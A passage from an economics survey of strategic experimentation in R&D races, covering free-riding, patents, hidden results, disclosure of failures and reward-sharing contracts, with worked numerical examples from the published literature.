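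A third firm makes this much worse. If it also stood to lose $5 million from a rival's discovery, the partners' cut-off would rise to 0.5, so they would not start the project. Three competing firms would still start it, and each would be worth $9.7 million, less than if none of them had known about it.

Wu shows that competitors reach the joint optimum only if a discovery leaves the losers exactly as well off as the safe project would. In the example, requiring the winner to pay the loser $5 million would achieve this. A discovery would then be worth $9 million more to the winner than the safe project, and both companies would stop at 0.222. The amount the winner keeps doesn't affect whether competition is efficient, because a larger prize makes partners search longer too.

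### Too much for the firms, but perhaps not for society

When society should stop research also depends on customers' gains, which partners ignore. If a new drug is no better than the old one and only moves patients from one company to the other, customers gain nothing, and research is a waste once the belief falls below 0.222. If customers gain $5 million from the discovery, society does best if research continues until the belief falls to 0.143, where competitors may well stop. If customers gain $10 million, the best cut-off is 0.105, and even competitors are likely to stop too early.

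Competitors who spend more on a project than they would as partners are not necessarily spending too much. Their fear of losing to each other makes up for not being paid for what customers gain. This is the usual argument against letting close competitors plan their research together.

### A rival's progress can be good and bad news

Racing and learning can have opposite effects on a firm's incentive to do research, most clearly when a product needs more than one discovery. In Choi's model, a rival that completes an intermediate stage is harder to beat, but its success also makes the project look easier. Choi sums up this second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" Earlier models of patent races left it out.

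Both effects can be large. Suppose a product takes two discoveries, made in sequence. Each takes a team two years on average if the project is easy and ten years if it is hard, and the companies initially think the two cases are equally likely. After a year in which neither succeeds, they put the chance that the project is easy at 31%. If A now makes the first discovery, that chance rises to 69%, because a success is five times as likely at any moment in an easy project. B's expected time per discovery falls from 7.5 years to 4.5. But B still needs two discoveries and A needs only one, so B's chance of winning the race falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

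Suppose also that the winner gets $16 million, the loser gets nothing, and a team costs $1 million a year. Just before A's discovery, B would lose an average of $1.4 million by staying in the race until the end, but just after it, B would make an average of $0.65 million. A's success could therefore keep B in a race it was about to leave. If both companies had known from the start that the project was easy, A's discovery would only have hurt B, cutting its expected profit from $5.5 million to $2.5 million.

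Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, give the example of superconductivity research. In 1986, Bednorz and Müller reported superconductivity in ceramic materials at 35 kelvin, which physicists had thought impossible. Other laboratories rushed into the field because this success had raised everyone's hopes and there was still plenty left to win. By 1987, one group had reached about 90 kelvin.

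Learning also makes it harder to say whether more competitors means more research. In Malueg and Tsutsui's race, firms don't know how hard the innovation is. For a given belief about its difficulty, each firm tends to spend more when it has more rivals. But a larger group of firms also learns faster, so they become pessimistic sooner if none succeeds. Malueg and Tsutsui conclude that the number of firms alone doesn't determine whether firms in a larger race spend more over time than firms in a smaller one.

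In the version of the illustration where a discovery leaves the other firms exactly as well off as before, all firms work at full strength until the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.143. If no one succeeds, four firms reach that point in about 11 months and two firms in about 21. The four-firm industry spends twice as much as the two-firm industry in the first 11 months, then spends nothing in the next ten while the two-firm industry continues. An economist who compared the two industries in a single year could therefore find that either one spends more, depending on the year.

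### Two routes to the same discovery

In the races described so far, a company that left could earn an income unrelated to the discovery. In Das and Klein's race, the safe option is an established method of seeking the same breakthrough, so both companies always race and choose only which method to use. In Alzheimer's research, for example, the established method is to build on an existing drug.

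Suppose two equal companies are competing for a $100 million prize. With the established method, each makes the breakthrough once every five years on average. The untried method never works if it is bad, but if it is good, a company using it succeeds once every two years on average. When the companies put the probability that it is good at 0.4, the untried method produces 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 successes a year on average, the same as the established one. Both companies switch to the established method at that point, as partners would. Das and Klein prove that this holds however strong the patents are.

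This result differs from Besanko and Wu's because the safe option is different. In their model, fear of losing makes firms do research they would otherwise drop. Here the firms can't do more research than they already do, and a firm that fears losing wants the method with the best chance of success, which is also what partners want. No firm gains by waiting for news about the untried method, because the first breakthrough ends the race and nobody needs the information after that.

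The results change if one company is better at the untried method. Suppose that, if the method is good, A still succeeds once every two years but B only once every two and a half. A always switches when the belief falls to 0.4. At a belief of 0.5, B is equally likely to succeed with either method, but a cartel would make B switch much earlier, at 0.65, so that B's failures don't discourage A.

Without patent protection, the companies split the prize equally, so B follows the cartel's plan voluntarily. Patents give B a reason to stay with the untried method for longer. If the winner takes everything, B continues until the belief that the method works falls to 0.46. Below 0.5, B would have a better chance of success with the established method, but it gives up some of that chance to discourage A. Das and Klein call this excess "duplication" in their 2020 paper and "clustering" in the version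 published in 2024.

If the winner gets 60% of the prize, B switches at exactly 0.5. B would then get $40 million if A won at once, and can expect the same amount if both companies fall back on the established method. B therefore has no reason to help or hinder A, and picks the method with the better immediate chance of success.

Das and Klein conclude that the breakthrough comes soonest on average at this intermediate level of protection, but that doesn't seem to hold. At a belief of 0.5, B has the same chance of success with either method, but only a failure with the untried method brings A closer to giving that method up. B would therefore bring the breakthrough forward by switching a little before the belief falls to 0.5. The table gives the average time to a breakthrough when both companies start at a belief of 0.8.

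| Winner's share of the prize | B switches at | Average time to the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, or a cartel | 0.65 | 709 days |
| 60% | 0.50 | 715 days |
| 100% | 0.46 | 717 days |

The cartel is the fastest of the three. Choosing the method with the best immediate chance of success at every belief doesn't necessarily lead to the earliest finish, because today's choice also affects what the companies later believe and do. So the model supports the claim that strong patents slow a race between unequal firms, but not that weak patents do.

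The delay is also only eight days in two years. Das and Klein suggest that their result may help to explain why drug research became less productive between 1990 and 2010, when an international agreement, TRIPS, obliged many countries to strengthen their drug patents. Eight days is far too short for that, although other numbers in the model could give a longer delay. The model also takes the amount of research as given, so it leaves out the main effect patents are supposed to have, which is to make companies spend more on research.

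Patents matter more in a race that firms can quit. Das and Klein describe a model by Wong (2018) in which each firm decides when to leave for good and the firms' chances of success are unrelated, so they learn nothing from each other. In this model, firms search too much if the winner takes everything and they start with different chances of success, and too little without patents. This again suggests that racing is wasteful because firms choose between research and leaving the race.

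### When the company that is behind stays in the race

Dosis and Muthoo study the two-stage race but let companies stop and restart whenever they like, whereas in Choi's model a company that leaves can't return. A company must complete a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to finish both gets a patent. Nobody knows at first whether the project is feasible. When one company completes the research stage, this proves to both that the project is feasible, but it also puts that company ahead.

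Suppose a team costs $1 million per period and completes a stage with probability 0.2 per period if the project is feasible. After one company has finished the research stage, the other chases it only if the patent is worth more than about $18.1 million.

If a patent is worth $18 million, the company that falls behind gives up, and the leader expects to make $13 million by finishing the project alone. Before either has succeeded, a trial costs $1 million and succeeds with probability 0.2p, where p is the probability the companies assign to the project being feasible. A company is willing to pay for another trial as long as 0.2p times $13 million exceeds $1 million. Research therefore stops when p falls to 0.385, which is also where the companies would stop if they maximized their joint profit. They still waste some money because both run a team at first. The model does not discount future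 money, so partners would save by using one team at a time.

If the patent is worth $19 million instead of $18 million, the company that is behind stays in the race, and the leader can expect only $10.8 million. The first success is therefore worth less, so both companies give up earlier, at a belief of 0.464, although the joint optimum is now to continue until 0.357. A fall in the value of a product can thus increase research. At a belief of 0.45, two companies would have stopped competing for the $19 million patent but would work at full strength for the $18 million one.

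Dosis and Muthoo attribute this early stopping to free-riding, but in the example free-riding explains only a small part of it. With a $19 million patent, the leader is worth $3.2 million less than if its rival had quit, but the rival gains only $0.2 million by staying. The other $3 million is spent on a second team that the project doesn't need, and the leader would lose that amount even if the rival got no benefit. Free-riding matters more for very valuable products. With a $50 million patent, the leader loses $10.1 million and the rival gains $7.1 million of it, so letting the other firm prove that the project is feasible becomes attractive.

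In the race for the $18 million patent, the leader would want to announce its success at once so that its rival gives up, but it would rather its rival didn't know in the race for the $19 million patent.

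## What happens when results or effort are hidden?

In Dosis and Muthoo's model, as in most of the models so far, every firm sees everything, so the leader can't choose whether its rival learns of its success. Real companies often see only part of a rival's research. They may know that a trial is under way but not how it is going, or see a patent without knowing how many attempts came before it. Each firm then has to guess the rest, and its rival can exploit that guess.

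### Seeing the trials but not the results

Renault and colleagues model two firms that take turns deciding whether to run a trial. Each firm can see whether the other runs a trial but not whether it succeeds. A firm that has succeeded knows that the project works and never stops, so when a firm keeps going, its rival can't tell whether it has succeeded or is still trying.

For example, suppose a trial costs $1 million and earns $2 million on average if the project is feasible. A trial succeeds 90% of the time if the project is feasible and always fails if it isn't. Money that arrives one round later is worth 10% less, so a profit of $1 million every round, starting next round, is worth $9 million today. Both firms initially believe there is a 45% chance that the project is feasible.

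If the results are public, only one trial takes place. After a failure, the belief falls to 0.076. Another trial would then lose $0.85 million on average, which is more than the $0.61 million value of its 6.8% chance of revealing a $9 million opportunity.

If the results are hidden, the game could go like this:

1. Company A runs a trial, which fails. A's belief falls to 0.076. B saw only that A ran a trial, which A would have done in any case, so B's belief is still 0.45.
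2. B runs a trial. It loses $0.1 million on average straight away, and B will soon be able to tell A's result from whether A continues. But there is a 4% chance that the project is feasible, A's trial failed and B's succeeds. That is worth $0.36 million, so B goes ahead. B's trial also fails.
3. A could now bluff. If it ran another trial, B would conclude that A had succeeded and would run another one too, and A could learn from it for free. But A would have to pay for a trial that it expects to fail. Bluffing would lose A about $0.18 million on average, while stopping and watching whether B continues is worth $0.61 million. A stops.
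4. B concludes that A failed, and stops too.

The firms run two trials, which is also the number that would be best for them jointly.

Renault and colleagues find that hiding the results never reduces research in any Nash equilibrium, because a firm that can't see its rival's results is at least as optimistic as one that knows they were all failures. They also show that two firms can't encourage each other forever. If both kept going whatever their results, their persistence would no longer be a sign of success, and each firm's own failures would eventually make it stop.

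A firm is also willing to continue slightly longer if doing so might draw in its rival. In the example, a lone firm stops when its belief is below 0.099, while a firm whose next trial would lead its rival to run one too stops when its belief is below 0.092. Renault and colleagues call this lower threshold the encouragement cut-off. Below it, a firm continues only if it is convinced that its rival has succeeded.

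This cut-off limits how much research the firms can do. A firm's own failures bring it below the cut-off after no more trials than the joint optimum requires in total. So in equilibria where firms don't randomise, the total is at most twice the joint optimum. It is also at most two trials short of the optimum. The small example reaches the maximum if the firms start at a belief of 0.36 instead of 0.45. One trial would then be best for them jointly, but B runs a second because it doesn't know that the first one failed.

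Both limits apply only to equilibria in which firms draw sensible conclusions from what they see and don't randomise, and these often don't exist when firms are patient. If firms randomise, they may stop researching at beliefs above the encouragement cut-off. The result that hiding doesn't reduce research is therefore better supported than the claim that it brings research close to the joint optimum.

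A similar effect can arise if one firm knows more at the start. Dong points out in *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (2021) that the better-informed firm's continued effort may signal optimism, which encourages the other firm to experiment.

### Comparing results later

Firms could also tell each other their results. Heidhues and colleagues let two firms exchange messages before each round. A firm that has succeeded has no reason to lie, because it will continue whatever its rival believes. A firm that has failed could claim a success to keep its rival working. But the rival would then be sure that the project works and would stop reporting its results, so the liar would learn nothing. Firms with private results can therefore always do what they could do if the results were public.

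Firms can do even better by delaying the exchange of results. In the earlier example with a safe income of $1 million a year, two partners would work at full strength for 2.4 years and then give up, at a belief of 0.083. Suppose two rivals also work for 2.4 years and compare results only at the end. They lose nothing by waiting, because they would have kept working during that time anyway. If neither succeeds, each has seen only its own failures before the exchange, so its belief is still 0.23, at which even a lone firm would continue. After the exchange, both beliefs fall to 0.083 and both firms stop, as partners would.

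A firm might still be tempted to pause and wait for the exchange. In one equilibrium, the rival takes a pause as proof of an earlier success, so it carries on without reporting anything and the firm that paused learns nothing. That inference is strange, since a firm that had succeeded would have no reason to pause. Heidhues and colleagues admit that it may be unconvincing, and Renault and colleagues rule it out. Heidhues and colleagues also construct an equilibrium in which the rival takes a pause as a sign of failure. This equilibrium holds if the firms are optimistic enough at the start to want to keep going anyway.

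In this setting, a rule requiring companies to publish each result immediately could reduce research, because in the equilibrium with public results they slow down and stop too early.

### Seeing success but not effort

Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, study a team working on a project that may not be feasible, where everyone sees a success but nobody sees how hard the others are trying. They find that members work less than they should and put work off. Effort declines over time but doesn't stop until the project succeeds, and the expected delay is longer in larger teams.

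For example, suppose a discovery would be worth $10 million to each firm, whoever makes it. A full research team costs $1 million a year and, if the project is feasible, makes the discovery once every two years on average. The discount rate is 10%. If the firms believe the project is feasible with probability p, a year's work by one team is worth $5p million to its own firm, so a firm considering only its own gain would stop when p falls to 0.2.

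A firm can do a piece of work now or a little later. If it waits, a rival may make the discovery first, and the firm saves the cost of the work. With N − 1 rivals each using a share k of their team, the expected saving is 0.5pk(N − 1) million dollars a year. But waiting also delays the net gain from the work, which costs 10% of 5p − 1 a year. Firms divide their teams when the two are equal, which gives

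k = 0.2(5 − 1/p)/(N − 1).

As the belief falls towards 0.2, the share falls towards zero without reaching it. At a belief of 0.5, two firms have 1.2 teams at work in total, and five firms have 0.75. If nobody succeeds, the belief takes 2.7 years to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 with two firms and 4.4 years with five.

One might expect firms to work harder if they could see each other's effort. In the example, they work much less:

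| Belief | Share of team, effort hidden | Share of team, effort visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 2% |

(The table is for two firms, in the symmetric equilibrium where effort depends only on the belief.)

If B can see that A is slacking, B knows that fewer trials have failed than if A had done its share, so B stays more hopeful and works harder later, which rewards A for slacking. If B can't see A's effort, it assumes that A has done its share and becomes pessimistic sooner. Bonatti and Hörner conclude that better monitoring doesn't necessarily reduce free-riding but that deadlines do.

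A deadline helps by limiting how long a firm can put off its work. Suppose the two firms in the example agree to drop the project after 14 months. Both then work at full strength from the start, and their belief falls to 0.23 by the deadline. Without a deadline, reaching that belief would take them 3.4 years. But each firm's expected profit rises only from $2.41 million to $2.43 million, because the firms abandon a project that is still worth pursuing. For the same reason, both would like to extend the deadline when it arrives, which makes it hard to enforce.

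If each firm can also hide its own successes, a deadline can give it a reason to do so. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and deadlines*, find that partners who haven't succeeded free-ride when the deadline is far away. When it is close, partners who have succeeded hide this to keep the others motivated.

Whether monitoring helps also depends on the kind of news. Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, study projects where the news is a public breakdown that proves the project is bad. In these projects, firms are better off when effort is visible. If effort is hidden, they choose at random when to stop, so they end up with different beliefs and coordinate badly.

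Letting the discoverer keep the whole gain can replace an agreement on research, as in the illustration with two prizes. Wu shows that rewarding the discoverer can restore efficiency even when effort is hidden. Wu also finds that dividing the reward according to the firms' effort at the moment of the breakthrough would work and would treat them more equally, but someone would have to be able to measure that effort.

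### Keeping quiet about a dead end

A company that finds an idea doesn't work usually has no duty to tell its competitors. *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (2011), an early version of a paper by Akcigit and Liu, describes how drug companies typically test 5,000 to 10,000 compounds against a protein involved in a disease. Only about 250 compounds reach preclinical testing, and the companies record the rest in private databases. Competitors may then test many of the same compounds.

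*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two companies that begin on a risky line of research and can switch to a safe one. Only the first company to succeed on each line earns anything from it. Companies can see each other's patents but not which line the other is working on. A company that finds that the risky line is a dead end moves to the safe line without saying so, because it has no competition there while its rival is still working on the risky one.

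This secrecy causes two kinds of loss. A company may continue with a line of research that its rival already knows to be worthless, or it may leave a good line too early. The second can happen when the stronger company has not patented anything for a long time, so the weaker one suspects that its rival has found a dead end and moved on.

Neither loss comes from free-riding. If dead ends were public, both companies would work on the risky line until one of them settled the question, and this would also be best for them jointly. In this model, good and bad outcomes take equally long to arrive, so a company learns nothing from its own lack of results. It becomes pessimistic only because its rival has reported nothing.

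Akcigit and Liu give a numerical example based on drug research. The risky drug is worth $1.4 billion, and the companies initially think it has a 17% chance of working. After 36 months with no news, the weaker company puts the chance at about 6% and switches to a safe drug worth $87 million. On average, the companies spend 14.9 years of research and $499 million for each successful risky drug. If they told each other about their dead ends, they would spend 11 years and $382 million.

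Almost all of the companies' own loss from secrecy comes from duplicating each other's dead ends. Even if the net return on the safe line is only $1, secrecy costs them $19.3 million, or 12% of what they could earn together. Early switching accounts for $24,000 of this, although customers might care more about it because it delays new drugs.

The $1 example is less worrying in practice, because a company with so little to gain from secrecy would probably publish its failure for the sake of its scientists' reputations. Under Akcigit and Liu's remedy, each company deposits money with a neutral body, and a company that proves a dead end is paid from its rival's deposit. In the $1 case, payments of 50 cents to the weaker company and 20 cents to the stronger one are enough to induce disclosure. If the net return on the safe line is $10 million, the payments are $4.7 million and $1.8 million, and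 they recover a loss of $22 million. The weaker company needs more because disclosure brings a stronger competitor onto its safe line.

Companies can't easily sell each other information about dead ends. A buyer would want to check that the line really is a dead end, but after checking, it would no longer need to pay. Akcigit and Liu therefore suggest that a third party reward companies for disclosing failures, much as a patent office rewards successes. They don't claim that their exact scheme is practical, since the right payments depend on details that an outsider wouldn't know. Proving a failure may also be harder than proving a success, because a half-hearted experiment can fail even if the idea is good. But the case for paying doesn't depend on exact amounts. Krieger's data on drug trials suggest that companies respond to news of a rival's failure, so the information has value beyond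 the company that owns it.

### Publishing early for fear of a rival

A firm may also settle for a minor result to publish before its rivals. In *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning*, Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2023) study two researchers who can stop at any time and publish their best result so far, with the whole reward going to the first to publish. They find that cooperating researchers continue for longer than competitors who can see each other's results. Whether competitors do better with public or private results is harder to determine.

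Suppose two laboratories can experiment for two rounds and think there is a 60% chance that a breakthrough is possible. In each round, a laboratory has a 20% chance of getting a result. If a breakthrough is possible, half of all results are breakthroughs, worth $8 million each. The others are minor results, worth $1 million each. Publishing a result one round later reduces its value by 10%.

Suppose one laboratory gets a minor result in the first round. If results are public and the other laboratory has nothing, continuing is worth $1.05 million, so the first laboratory continues. If results are private, there is a 16% chance that the other laboratory also has a minor result and is about to publish it. Continuing is then worth only $0.88 million, compared with $0.92 million for publishing at once, so the first laboratory publishes, even though the other usually has nothing.

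If each laboratory's chance of getting a result is 40% instead of 20%, the comparison reverses. Two laboratories that both have minor results would each rush to publish if results were public, but when results are private, neither knows that the other is ready, and both continue.

Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues find that public results lead to more experimentation and higher welfare if a breakthrough is unlikely to be possible, breakthroughs are rare even when possible, and experiments often produce nothing. They think these conditions describe much of science, which would support sharing results more freely. When the prospects are better, private results can lead to more experimentation, but the extra experimentation is not always an improvement. In one of their examples, two researchers with private results continue past the point where they would stop if they cooperated, because neither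 knows that the other has also found only something minor.

Their conclusion differs from that of Renault and colleagues because, in a race to publish, a rival's unknown results are both a reason for hope and a threat. In the model of Renault and colleagues, one firm's success doesn't hurt the other, so uncertainty about a rival can only make a firm more hopeful.

### Results that arrive late

Even when nobody hides anything, results can take years. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a stream of investors who each decide once how much to put into an uncertain innovation. Each investment produces its outcome after a fixed delay, and only the first success earns the prize.

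Without the delay, investors put in as much as they can until the belief falls to a cut-off, then stop for good. With the delay, an investor has to consider everyone who has invested recently and is still waiting for results, since one of them may already be certain to win.

In one numerical example, results take one year, a year of full investment costs a fifth of the prize, and a feasible project succeeds at a rate of 0.7 a year. If investors initially put the chance that the innovation is feasible at 0.4, they invest fully for a little under six months. By then, the chance that the innovation is feasible and that no investment already made will win the prize has fallen to 0.29, and investing is no longer worthwhile. Nobody invests until the first results come in at the end of the year. If these are failures, investment resumes at 40% of the maximum, declines to 32%, and then stops again.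 In the next wave, it declines from 13% to 10%.

With a starting belief of 0.9, investment falls without pauses, and pauses also disappear if the delay is short enough. Over time, investors put in the same total as a single agency would if it funded everyone and collected the prize. But the agency would time the investment better, because it could hold some back until it saw the earlier results.

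Free-riding plays no part in such a pause, since each investor has only one chance to invest, though to an outsider the firm would seem to be waiting to learn from its rivals. Klein and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Gordon, Marlats and Ménager, in which partners on a feasible project see each other's results after a delay. Those partners also alternate between high and low effort, but because one of them may have already finished the project.

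Klein and colleagues cite evidence that American companies' research spending tends to stop and then rise sharply. That fits their model, but it would also happen if starting a research programme had a large fixed cost. The pauses disappear in their model if the cost per unit rises with the amount invested, although investment can still go up and down.

The table sets out how research differs from the joint optimum in each case.

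| What firms see | Source | Research compared with the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and results | Keller and colleagues | Too little and too slow |
| Effort only | Renault and colleagues | From two trials too few to twice as many, if firms don't randomise |
| Effort, plus results they agree to exchange later | Heidhues and colleagues | Can match it |
| Successes only, on a shared project | Bonatti and Hörner | Too little and too slow |
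| Patents, but not dead ends or effort | Akcigit and Liu | Too much on dead ends, too little on good lines |
| Only their own results, in a race to publish | Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues | Often too little, sometimes too much |
| Effort and results, but results arrive late | Klein and colleagues | Right total, badly timed |

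## Can competing firms overcome free-riding without a joint research plan?

Rivals who can see each other's research usually do less of it, or do it more slowly, than they would under a joint plan. Firms may be unwilling to agree on research budgets, or competition law may forbid it, but four things can still bring them closer to the joint optimum. One firm's success may draw the others back into research, or each firm may keep working because the others would stop if it didn't. Firms can also agree in advance how to divide the reward for a discovery, or the law can make a firm that copies a discovery pay for it.

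### Successes that bring rivals back

In the running example, one success proves that the risky project works. Suppose instead that a bad project also succeeds occasionally, 0.1 times a year on average, compared with 0.5 times for a good one. A success then raises the belief that the project is good but doesn't prove it. Each success is still worth $4 million, so a team earns $2 million a year on a good project and $0.4 million on a bad one, compared with $1 million on the safe project. A firm working alone gives up on the risky project when its belief that the project is good falls to 0.137.

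At that belief, a team on the risky project costs the firm $0.38 million a year in lost income. The team succeeds about 0.155 times a year, and a success would raise the belief to 0.443. A lone firm would then be worth $12.46 million, $2.46 million more than with the safe project. The chance of a success is therefore worth 0.155 × 2.46 = $0.38 million a year, which just covers the cost. If the firm has a rival, both would work at full strength at 0.443 and learn from each other, so each would be worth $12.73 million. The chance of a success is then worth $0.42 million a year, so the firm gains by continuing past the point where it would have given up alone.

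A firm does more research now because its rivals may do more later, and it wants their results sooner. Bolton and Harris first described this encouragement effect in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), for an equilibrium where all firms behave alike and news about the project arrives continuously. Keller and Rady proved that when news comes as occasional successes, the effect occurs in every Markov perfect equilibrium.

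The effect occurs only if the rivals' later work is useful to the firm that drew them back in, so it is absent when the first success leaves nothing more to learn. It also disappears if firms don't discount the future, as in Keller and Rady's later model, because they don't mind how long the information takes to arrive.

Encouragement is weak even where it exists. In the example, two rivals in the symmetric equilibrium stop at a belief of 0.131 instead of 0.137, and five rivals stop at 0.127. Two partners would continue to 0.088 and five to 0.043, so encouragement closes only about a tenth of the gap. Two rivals also start to cut back at 0.303, a belief at which partners would still work at full strength.

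Encouragement could be stronger where discoveries build on each other. In *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, Li (2021) models innovators who divide their resources between exploring, which creates public knowledge, and earning money from what they already know. When everyone explores, each innovator gains knowledge from the others faster, which makes better innovations possible later and gives each a further reason to explore. Li finds that this feedback can substantially reduce free-riding.

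### Threats to stop

Hörner and colleagues allow the threats that a Markov perfect equilibrium rules out. The firms in their model make decisions at short, regular intervals and remember what each firm has done.

In the normal phase of the equilibrium, every firm works at full strength until the belief falls to a low cut-off. If one firm slacks, they all enter a punishment phase, in which nobody works on the risky project unless the belief is close to 1. In each period of that phase, a public random draw decides whether they return to normal, but if any firm breaks the punishment, it continues.

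The firms have good reason to carry out this threat. Below the lone firm's cut-off, a firm whose rivals have stopped wants to stop too. Above it, a firm might prefer to work alone, but it holds back because doing so may let joint work resume.

At the belief where two partners would stop, each firm values one team's news at half of that team's cost. Without the threat, a firm that stops saves the whole cost and loses only its own team's news. With the threat, its rival also stops and doesn't follow up any success it has just had. The firm that stopped first therefore loses both teams' news, which is worth the whole cost to it, so each firm has the same incentive as the partnership.

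This argument fails if the rival's last success would tempt the slacking firm to continue alone. In the example, a success at the two partners' cut-off raises the belief from 0.088 to 0.325, where even a lone firm wants to work. The punishment is then too mild to support the joint optimum, but it still reduces free-riding.

| Belief at which research stops | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
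| One firm on its own | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Symmetric equilibrium without threats | 0.131 | 0.127 |
| Best equilibrium with threats | 0.114 | 0.046 |
| Joint optimum | 0.088 | 0.043 |

Threats work better in larger groups because partners in a larger group would keep researching at lower beliefs, where a single success matters less. With eight firms, the joint cut-off is 0.028, and a success there raises the belief only to 0.127. A lone firm would not work at that belief, so the threat is strong enough for the firms to reach the joint optimum. Hörner and colleagues prove that when news comes only as successes, firms can reach the joint optimum exactly when a success at the joint cut-off leaves the belief no higher than the lone firm's cut-off.

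If one success proves that the project works, every firm will work after it regardless of what anyone did before, so firms cannot threaten to punish a free-rider then. No firm therefore continues below the lone firm's cut-off, but threats can still make every firm work at full strength until that point. Threats can remove the delay, which caused most of the loss in the running example, but not the early stop. Hörner and colleagues note that the same holds in Besanko and Wu's model when a discovery benefits the rival, so cooperation still leads to more research there.

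Threats work best when news arrives gradually, for example through sales figures that rise and fall a little every week. Any number of firms can then achieve the joint optimum. Small changes in the belief never give a slacking firm a reason to continue alone, and a firm that keeps working always has a good chance that the belief will soon rise a little. If the time between decisions is Δ, a firm that slacks saves an amount proportional to Δ but loses at least an amount proportional to Δ^0.75. For short enough intervals, the loss is larger than the saving. If Δ is 0.0001, for instance, Δ^0.75 is 0.001.

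Firms that can make threats may also end up worse off than if they couldn't. If each expects the others to hold back, they can be stuck in an equilibrium where each is worth no more than a lone firm, or $12.91 million in the running example. The theory doesn't ensure that they reach the good equilibrium instead. But the good one is easy to describe, since all the firms do the same thing and keep working unless someone has slacked. Unlike firms that take turns, they don't have to agree on who goes first.

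The results also hold only if firms can react quickly. Between quarterly reviews, even gradual news can change the belief a lot, and a slacking firm could take advantage of this.

### Dividing the reward in advance

Companies can also change each other's incentives with money. Competitors reach the joint optimum if a discovery leaves the loser exactly as well off as the safe project would, and Wu's remedy is a contract that ensures this. In the illustration with two prizes, a discovery left the discoverer worth $24 million and the other company worth $20 million. Under the contract, the loser would pay the discoverer $10 million and keep $10 million, the amount the safe project would have given it.

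Wu compares this to a betting pool among fishermen who don't know whether a lake has any fish. Each puts money into a pot, and the first to catch a fish wins it. If nobody catches one, they get their money back. Similarly, each company could deposit $10 million at the start, so that the winner doesn't have to collect from a reluctant loser afterwards.

To enforce this contract, a court or regulator has to know who made the discovery and what the loser's business is worth with and without it. It doesn't need to know when the research began, how hard each company worked, or how likely success was. Wu proves that jointly optimal research is the only equilibrium under this contract, even if the companies can't see each other's effort.

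Sometimes nobody can say who made the discovery, as when two mathematicians prove a theorem together. The contract can then base the payments on the share of resources each side had on the project at the moment of discovery. In the example, each company is guaranteed $10 million, and they split the remaining $24 million in that proportion. If both companies are working at full strength, they get $22 million each. If A is at full strength but B has only half its team on the project, A gets $26 million and B gets $18 million.

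This gives the same incentives because a company's share of the effort at any moment is also its probability of being the one that makes the discovery. Earlier effort doesn't matter, so the companies don't have to keep records of it. Since nobody knows when a discovery will come, a company can't gain by waiting and then making a burst of effort at the end.

Simpler contracts don't work. An equal split makes the companies stop too early. If the discoverer takes everything, the companies keep researching until their belief falls to between 0.045 and 0.059, instead of stopping at 0.083, because each is afraid of losing.

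Wu's contract assumes that the companies are equally good at research. If one learns faster, the joint optimum may require the slower company to stop earlier, and a single bonus can't give both the right incentive. Wu accepts that such cases need stronger contracts. The contract can still work for companies of different sizes, but a company with two teams, for instance, needs a guarantee worth what two teams would earn on the safe project.

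### Making the copier pay

The companies so far all worked on the same uncertain project. *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2008) considers firms that have different ideas and can wait to copy another firm's success. Suppose two companies each have an idea for a drug with a 20% chance of working. A trial costs nothing, but each company can commit to only one project. A sole seller of a drug would earn $100 million, and two sellers of the same drug would earn $70 million each.

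The company that goes first expects 0.2 × 70 = $14 million, because its rival will copy a success. The company that waits expects the same $14 million from copying a success. If the first company fails, the second can also try its own idea with no rival left to copy it, which adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = $16 million, for a total of $30 million. Each company would rather wait, although together they would expect $44 million if one went first immediately.

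In the only symmetric equilibrium, each company starts at a random time. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting costs a company $1.4 million a year, but it gains $16 million if its rival starts first. Waiting and starting are equally good if the rival starts at a rate of 1.4/16 = 0.0875 per year. In general, the rate is rβ/(1 − p), where r is the discount rate, p is an idea's chance of working, and β is the profit of one of two sellers divided by the profit of a sole seller. On average, nearly six years pass before either company starts, and the companies are together worth $28 million instead of $44 million.

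Now suppose the copier has to pay the pioneer $45 million. A company that starts while its rival waits expects 0.2 × (70 + 45) = $23 million, and the company that waits expects 0.2 × (70 − 45) + 16 = $21 million. So neither wants to wait unless its rival is about to start. If both start at once, each expects only $20 million, so one still does better by following the other. The delay disappears, and the second company can still copy a success.

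The payment has to be between $40 million and $50 million. If it is lower, the company that waits still does better, and if it is higher, copying is worth less than the $20 million the second company expects from its own idea. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that any payment in this range leads to the best outcome in every equilibrium, which seems slightly too strong. If the companies decide at the same moments and the payment is $45 million, there is also an equilibrium in which each starts with probability 2/3 at every opportunity. Half the time they start together, and they make $42 million on average. A payment close to $40 million avoids this, because going first and going second are then worth the same.

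A payment from the copier works better than a subsidy for running trials because a company receives the payment only if it went first and its rival followed. If the subsidy is less than $50 million per trial, there is still an equilibrium with delay, although the wait is shorter. If it is more, both companies can start at once and lose the chance to copy.

A patent office is unlikely to know the right amount. In practice, the companies would probably negotiate a licence, and the fee would depend on what the pioneer could win in court. Damages equal to the pioneer's lost profit would be $30 million here, which is too little because the average wait would still be one year, down from nearly six. If the pioneer has only a 60% chance of winning its case, damages have to be between 2.2 and 2.8 times the lost profit.

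Setting the payment wrong does not cost the companies much, however. Together they are worth $40 million if the payment is $30 million, and the same if it is so high that nobody copies and both start at once. Without any payment, they are worth only $28 million.

Licensing also requires that the pioneer earn at least as much by sharing its discovery as by keeping it to itself. When this condition holds, *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) finds that the prospect of selling a licence makes firms explore more projects.

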